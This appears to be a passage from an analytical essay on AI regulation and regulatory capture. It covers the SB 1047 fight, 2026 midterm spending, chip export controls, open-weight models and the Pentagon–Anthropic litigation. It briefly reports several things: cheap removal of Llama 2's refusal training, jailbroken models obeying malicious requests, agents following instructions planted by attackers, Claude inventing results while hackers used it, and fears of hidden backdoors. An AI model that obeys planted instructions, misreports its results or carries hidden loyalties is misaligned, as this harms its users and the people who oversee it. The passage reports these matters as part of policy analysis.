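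Anyone could watch the testimony, but *Time* had to use freedom-of-information requests to get the European paper. What companies ask for in public is therefore a biased sample of everything they ask for. More lobbying can also go unnoticed now, because the number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

### Who wanted SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave companies that had called for regulation a specific bill to support. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

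| | Position in 2024 | Stake in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it, saying that rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of California | The bill covered its largest models |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | The bill covered it, but it already had a published safety policy |
| Google | Opposed it | The bill covered its models, and as a cloud provider it would have had to check who was renting large amounts of computing power |
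| Meta | Opposed it, saying that it would discourage open releases | It might have been liable for what others did with its open-weight models |
| Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Opposed it on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers | Most of their start-ups fell below the threshold, but many built on open models |
| Elon Musk | Supported it, calling it a "tough call" | His company xAI was training models large enough to come under the bill |

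Anthropic's response to California's AI safety bill shows how the argument that safety science is immature can help limit regulation. In August 2024, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In the same letter, which Yew and Judge quote, he called the science's early stage "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". By then, legislators had dropped a planned new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, much as Anthropic had asked. These changes might have kept California from enforcing premature standards, but they would also have made it harder for officials to challenge a bad safety plan before it failed. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because he thought that singling out the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

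This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that large AI firms want strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the firms best able to afford compliance with SB 1047, and all three opposed it. Their opposition is consistent with the concerns of most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed earlier that year, who mainly feared weak or absent rules.

The narrower claim that large firms want rules that cost their rivals more than themselves could still be true. SB 1047 exempted most small developers, so it resembled the case in the worked example where the newcomer is exempt and the incumbent can only lose. Its defeat therefore doesn't show how the same firms would respond to a rule that covered everybody. Musk's support for the bill is also ambiguous. The bill would have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, but he had warned about AI for a decade and his own company would have had to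 comply.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms through which companies influence regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The last category, which is the largest, includes funding research, hyping a technology, playing down its harms, and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety but does little about it.

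To check the list, the researchers drew 25 articles at random from those they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their disagreements. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the first 25 articles and 170 in the Reuters reports.

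Influence over debate was the most frequent category, followed by evasion of the law. Disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them were among the most common individual mechanisms, apparently appearing in 17% and 14% of the articles, respectively. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. This difference may reflect what reporters can see more than how much lobbying goes on.

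The counts depend heavily on judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The definition is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law, which is wrong but doesn't necessarily influence a regulator. Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters reports, so their method finds one in most articles about AI regulation. They say they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a rule.

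The study's list also has no separate entry for seeking a costly rule to burden competitors, which Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of doing. The nearest entries cover companies that set industry standards among themselves or through a monopoly. The study is a useful catalogue of how companies resist rules, but it can't show whether they resist rules more often than they exploit them.

### Accusing others of capture

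Warning that a rule would be captured can help an industry escape regulation it doesn't want. Some writers call this tactic *reverse regulatory capture*. The warning works best on people who already distrust large companies, because it implies that a rule meant to restrain those companies would actually benefit them.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's theory in this way in a June 2023 essay, casting AI executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. He had money at stake as well, since his firm invests in many technology start-ups that such rules might hold back. But it also invests in OpenAI, so he could have profited from a licence that protected OpenAI from competition. We can't tell from these interests whether he was right about the executives.

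Appeals to innovation are a more common way to resist regulation than safety arguments. Birhane and colleagues found a justification for capture in 49 of the 100 articles they studied. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16, complaints about red tape in 15, and appeals to economic competitiveness in 12. Warnings about the national interest, such as losing the "AI race", were also among the most frequent justifications.

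Companies can use competition with China to justify requests that have little to do with safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. It also asked for relief from state AI laws in the same submission. The race is real, but a rule harms the American position only to the extent that it takes up time or money. A company loses some staff time if it has to publish a safety plan, but it could lose its lead if it has to stop training for a year. Opponents of regulation who make the same argument against both rules haven't considered how much time or money each would take.

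### The case for restraint

Someone with nothing to gain could still oppose a central AI regulator. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues against one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that frontier AI is dangerous enough to need governing, and wants developers to test their models, protect them against misuse and inform the public. But he doubts that a single government agency would regulate AI well.

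AI companies wouldn't be the only ones lobbying a general AI regulator. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who have a lot of political influence. A general regulator would give them one place to ask for limits on their new competitor. For example, they might seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule could make legal or medical help more expensive without making it safer. Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly, instead of leaving them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

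AI also changes faster than legal definitions. Ball points out that many thresholds written for one way of building models did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He doubts that Congress would fund good enforcement. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but outdated computer systems and too little money.

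Ball adds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. He offers little evidence beyond a footnote, where he writes that large firms have more often exploited existing rules, as Amazon did with antitrust law. Exceptions include Facebook's advertisements calling for new internet regulation around 2020. The fight over SB 1047 fits his observation, but Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency does not. Neither do OpenAI and Anthropic's September 2026 requests for mandatory federal rules, which came after Ball wrote.

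He proposes instead that competing private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection is valuable to an incumbent, so even a sincere proposal for regulatory restraint can serve some supporters' own interests, just as a safety rule can.

### The fight over state laws

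*Preemption* occurs when a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. A company that sells AI across the United States would understandably prefer one law to fifty. But if the national law is weaker than the state laws it replaces, preemption is a form of deregulation.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, with almost nothing to replace that regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so companies that wanted certainty still needed Congress to act.

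In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a trade. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, their draft of nearly 300 pages would have put versions of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded the federal centre that tests models. In return for companies, the draft would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

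Prominent safety groups rejected the draft and called its preemption clause a sign of industry capture. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings but didn't discuss what the draft would do for safety. The charge of capture thus helped defeat a bill containing some of the duties that safety advocates wanted. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups were betting on a better deal later and were tied to allies, such as labour unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never have accepted this one. He admits the bill would probably have failed anyway.

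The groups also had a reasonable argument that states can act when Congress doesn't, and that a federal law that later proved inadequate would have left states unable to fill the gap. Companies' complaint about a patchwork of laws is strongest when those laws conflict, and weaker for frontier safety, where New York copied California's revenue threshold.

### Election money on both sides

Preemption also divided the industry's donors. Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending and results in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

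| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

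Other totals differ because they count different things. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts the industry's contributions to political groups at over $180 million by September, but the groups may not have spent that money yet. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million of super PAC spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Crypto accounted for $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI, well below the $117 million in the table. Part of the gap may arise because Public First's figure is self-reported. The two networks spent roughly $80 million to $120 million.

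Leading the Future depended on very few donors. It had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). All but about $800,000 came from Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, its two founders, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, who gave $12.5 million each. On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

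Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June although his supporters outspent Leading the Future. Leicht notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start. The loss is therefore weak evidence that opposing AI companies ends a politician's career. The effect on other politicians may matter more than the result. Leicht reports that congressional leaders now encourage members to take no position on AI, which suits companies that want no new rules, even if their candidates lose.

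The success rates in the table are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. However, Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

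*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Public First also backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A national swing to the Democrats therefore explains much of both networks' record. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI, though Trump can veto its bills until January 2029.

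### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

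Seven AI companies made a similar set of promises to President Biden in July 2023, and others joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where publishing details could help an attacker. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they had, which is a good reason to have an auditor check.

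As with embedded evaluators, the accord's value depends on how independent the auditor is and what it may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules earlier that month, so their signatures don't show that they preferred a voluntary arrangement. But the accord gives opponents of legislation a convenient reason to wait and see whether it works.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Enforcement would require clear public commitments and a commission willing to pursue companies for breaking an agreement with the President.

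## Security claims by governments and against foreign rivals

When Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic and five other companies in September 2026, his administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. In March his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to national security, and a federal appeals court had upheld one version of that decision four days before the signing. A government can often adopt a safety rule itself, while companies have to persuade someone else to adopt one. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a government on national security.

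Governments are incumbents too, and a measure against a real danger can also protect a state's lead over its rivals or an administration's authority at home.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and many of its scientists expected others to build them within a few years. That March a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department published a plan to prevent an arms race. David Lilienthal, head of a public electricity authority, led the panel that drafted the plan. Much of the reasoning came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb.

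The panel thought inspection alone would fail. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The panel proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials. An inspector who found a secret uranium mine wouldn't need to prove what it was for, because the mine itself would break the treaty.

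President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. In his speech on 14 June 1946, he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

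Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out controls separately. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. The United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations, so the Soviet government expected an authority without a veto to serve American interests. The authority would also have had a say in where the Soviet Union could build nuclear power stations.

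The order of the steps mattered because either side might back out halfway.

| Where the process stops | What the United States has | What the Soviet Union has |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Bombs, plants and expertise | A secret bomb programme |
| Baruch's order, with controls working but no disarmament yet | Bombs, plants, expertise and knowledge of Soviet uranium deposits | No bomb programme, and foreign inspectors on its territory |
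| Gromyko's order, with the bombs destroyed but no controls yet | Plants and expertise | A secret programme that nobody can inspect |

Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. A government that trusted itself and distrusted its rival would have done this even if it sincerely wanted disarmament. But the sequence Baruch proposed also kept the American monopoly in place for as long as possible, and Truman wanted that. He told Baruch in July that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. American forces were testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll the same month.

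The UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor a few days earlier, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

Historians divide the blame differently. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) emphasises American overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, and officials who believed him saw little reason to compromise. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a better offer would have worked, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Barton Bernstein argued in a 1974 article that neither government would take the risks the other required. Bernstein's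 view fits the table best. Acheson thought Baruch's talk of punishment had made Soviet acceptance even less likely, but removing it would not have changed the order of steps.

### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, openly gives some states more rights than others. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but sets no deadline.

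India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After it tested weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". The five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons far longer than many members hoped. They have fewer than during the Cold War, but mainly because Washington and Moscow made separate agreements with each other.

The treaty may still have benefited the countries it disadvantages. Sweden, for example, gave up the option of a bomb but gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same. Such a country should compare the treaty with a world where many states have bombs, not one where it alone acquires them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

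That comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect, because the superpowers also protected their allies and pressured them not to build bombs. Countries that didn't want the bomb were also the most likely to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. So the treaty probably reduced a real danger, although it gave the most powerful states the best terms.

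AI would be harder to divide in this way. Even a country that knows how a bomb works needs large plants to make the material, and inspectors can look for those plants. But others can copy a trained AI model in hours. Governments that want to restrict AI have therefore concentrated on chips, which are harder to copy.

### Limits on chips for China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said it had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

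The security argument is that the chips used to train chatbots can also train systems for cyberattacks, surveillance or weapons, and a seller can't ensure that a buyer uses them only for civilian work. Chips are also practical to restrict because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. But Sullivan wanted more than to deny China particular weapons. He wanted a lead "as large as possible", a goal that sets no point at which the danger would be small enough to lift the restrictions.

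American officials have not applied the export controls on chips consistently. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower links. The Commerce Department restricted that version too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, announced in July that it would grant licences, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. He may have thought the security risk was small, or that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Either way, his government now had a financial interest in sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

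Nvidia opposes the controls, which threatened its sales in China. Those sales, including Hong Kong, came to about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

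Anthropic wants stricter export controls. In an April 2025 post, it recommended more money for enforcement and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Anthropic stands to gain if the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. But Nvidia supplies Anthropic, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei compared selling the new chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company interested only in profit would probably have avoided antagonizing such an important partner.

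OpenAI later joined this side. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and equipment. OpenAI has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic, because cheap Chinese models compete with its products.

### What the chip controls have achieved

American export controls have caused Chinese AI companies some difficulty. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia made.

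US export controls have not kept all advanced AI chips out of China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model, released that December, on 2,048 Nvidia chips with slower links. Nvidia had been free to sell those chips to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence that the first export rule had a gap than that the controls had failed, as some people concluded.

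The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The chip controls may have had an effect even though this lag is short, because imitating a discovery is easier than making it, and without the controls Chinese developers might have drawn level. Such estimates also compare each country's best models, while a chip shortage may do more to limit how many copies of a model a country can run. That limit would matter to a military or an economy that needed millions of AI workers, even if the country's best model were nearly as good. Nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited chips, so claims that the controls have clearly worked or clearly failed are both too strong.

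### China investigates Nvidia

The Chinese government has made security claims against the same chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let someone track a chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied it, and the regulator published no evidence. Within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

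The suspicion was understandable. In May, American legislators had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required exported AI chips to include a way of checking their location. The bill's supporters wanted to catch smugglers, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask what else such a mechanism might do.

China had other motives too. Discouraging purchases of the H20 helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Shortly before the summons, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology, which reportedly angered Chinese leaders. China had also opened a separate competition inquiry into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after new American chip restrictions, and it announced a preliminary finding against the company on 15 September 2025, during trade talks with the United States. The timing suggests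 that China used the inquiries as leverage, but it doesn't show whether the chips are safe.

### Models that anyone can download

Export controls on chips don't restrict a Chinese model that its developer has already published. The security argument against such a model is that nobody can recall it or monitor its users, and that users can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, but lets it answer questions it would have refused. Security researchers can learn from such models, though Flick thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit.

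The danger that open models add depends on what people could do without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured it. Restricting an open model achieves little if it only repeats information found in library books, but the marginal risk may be large if it can find and exploit new software flaws.

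Closed developers also have a commercial reason to object, since open-weight models undercut their prices. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, which supports open software, that open-weight models trailed the best closed American models by only a little over four months.

A short gap strengthens both the misuse argument and the commercial motive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the estimate also holds for dangerous capabilities, which it may not, an equally capable open model would appear in about January 2027, without OpenAI's safeguards. That would give regulators only four months to prepare and OpenAI only four months to charge a premium for being ahead. The companies will therefore probably complain more loudly as the gap closes, whether they mainly fear misuse or competition.

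Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, criticised one such warning in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his view that companies like Anthropic used questionable studies to drive out open-source competitors. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta published open-weight models.

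The incident supports neither side very well. The hackers used a closed model, so the attack wasn't evidence that open models are more dangerous, and Anthropic's report didn't depend on that claim. But Anthropic noticed the hackers and banned their accounts, which the publisher of a downloaded model couldn't have done. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented results, which made the attack less impressive. A company that only wanted to frighten legislators might have left that out.

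Official warnings about Chinese models also mix evidence with self-interest. In September 2025 the federal centre that tests AI models reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The second result should worry anyone who uses DeepSeek for legitimate work. The first is weaker evidence about the risk of deliberate misuse, because a criminal can also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model.

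By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it "very suspicious" that American companies asked for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices, but she also believes their worry is genuine. Loke's mixed explanation is more plausible than either motive alone, and it raises the question of whether any proposed restriction would cover American models with the same capabilities. A ban on Chinese models alone would protect American developers while leaving equally capable American models available to criminals.

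### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

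On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

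The department put its reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that an AI model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He feared that its behaviour could drift, or that Anthropic could disable it during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The next day Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws.

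Some of Michael's fears are standard concerns in AI safety. Researchers worry about hidden loyalties in AI models and can't yet rule them out by inspection. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, which makes the risk a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic. The government also abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it, since the company has no access to the copies the military runs.

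Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in sensitive government work.

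The other designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it two to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the different outcomes largely to the wording of the two laws.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
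| Broadest act listed | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law for hostile actors who use deception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her calling the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

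The majority's reading covers many suppliers, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the department could use the law to pressure contractors over ordinary licence terms that they had openly disclosed. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson made a similar point in her dissent.

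The government had a reasonable concern. The military shouldn't depend on software that might refuse a lawful order, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such software creates for commanders. Anthropic can't change the copy the military has today, but it trains the model that will replace it. The department tests each new model before using it, though a test may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions.

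This concern justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. It doesn't justify Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The order did little for soldiers, but it showed other suppliers that they could lose business by disagreeing publicly. Anthropic had something to gain from refusing, since some customers like a company that stands by its principles, but it told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

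Anthropic's own safety warnings have also been used against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court to leave the ruling in place, citing the company's statements about the threats frontier AI poses. The warnings give the government reason to be careful with all frontier models, but not to be more careful with Anthropic's than with others. If officials treat such statements as admissions, other developers will learn not to share their concerns.

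The dispute was unresolved in late November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. But unless the full court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid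 contractors to use it in their work for the department.

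## How to judge a safety claim from someone who gains by it

A Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's safety warnings as a reason to keep the company out of military work. David Sacks dismissed much the same warnings as an attempt at regulatory capture. The think tank took the warnings at face value, and Sacks looked at who would profit from them, but neither approach tests whether they are true.

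A roofer who tells a homeowner that she needs a new roof will earn money if she believes him. His motive doesn't change the condition of her roof, but it affects how likely he is to say the same thing about a sound one. If he says it to everybody, she has learned nothing about her roof from him and should inspect it herself from the attic.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and its developer then warns her that it is. If the system is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the developer would give this warning. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely the developer would be to give the same warning if the system were safe.

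In a hypothetical set of 100 situations, 30 are dangerous, and a developer warns in 27 of them. If warnings bring the developer customers or helpful rules, it might also warn in 42 of the 70 harmless situations. Then 27 of its 69 warnings would be true, and a warning should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.3 to about 0.39. If warnings cost the developer money, it might warn in only 7 of the harmless situations. Then 27 of its 34 warnings would be true, and a warning should raise the estimate to about 0.79.

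The same reasoning applies to a company that says there is nothing to worry about. Suppose it would say so 90% of the time when there is no danger. When there is danger, it would say so 60% of the time if it gains by reassuring people, and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| What the legislator hears | Her estimate of the danger, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|
| A warning from a company that profits by warning | 0.39 |
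| A warning from a company that loses by warning | 0.79 |
| Reassurance from a company that profits by reassuring | 0.22 |
| Reassurance from a company that loses by reassuring | 0.05 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI companies warn of dangers that don't exist. But a self-interested warning is still some evidence of danger if the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

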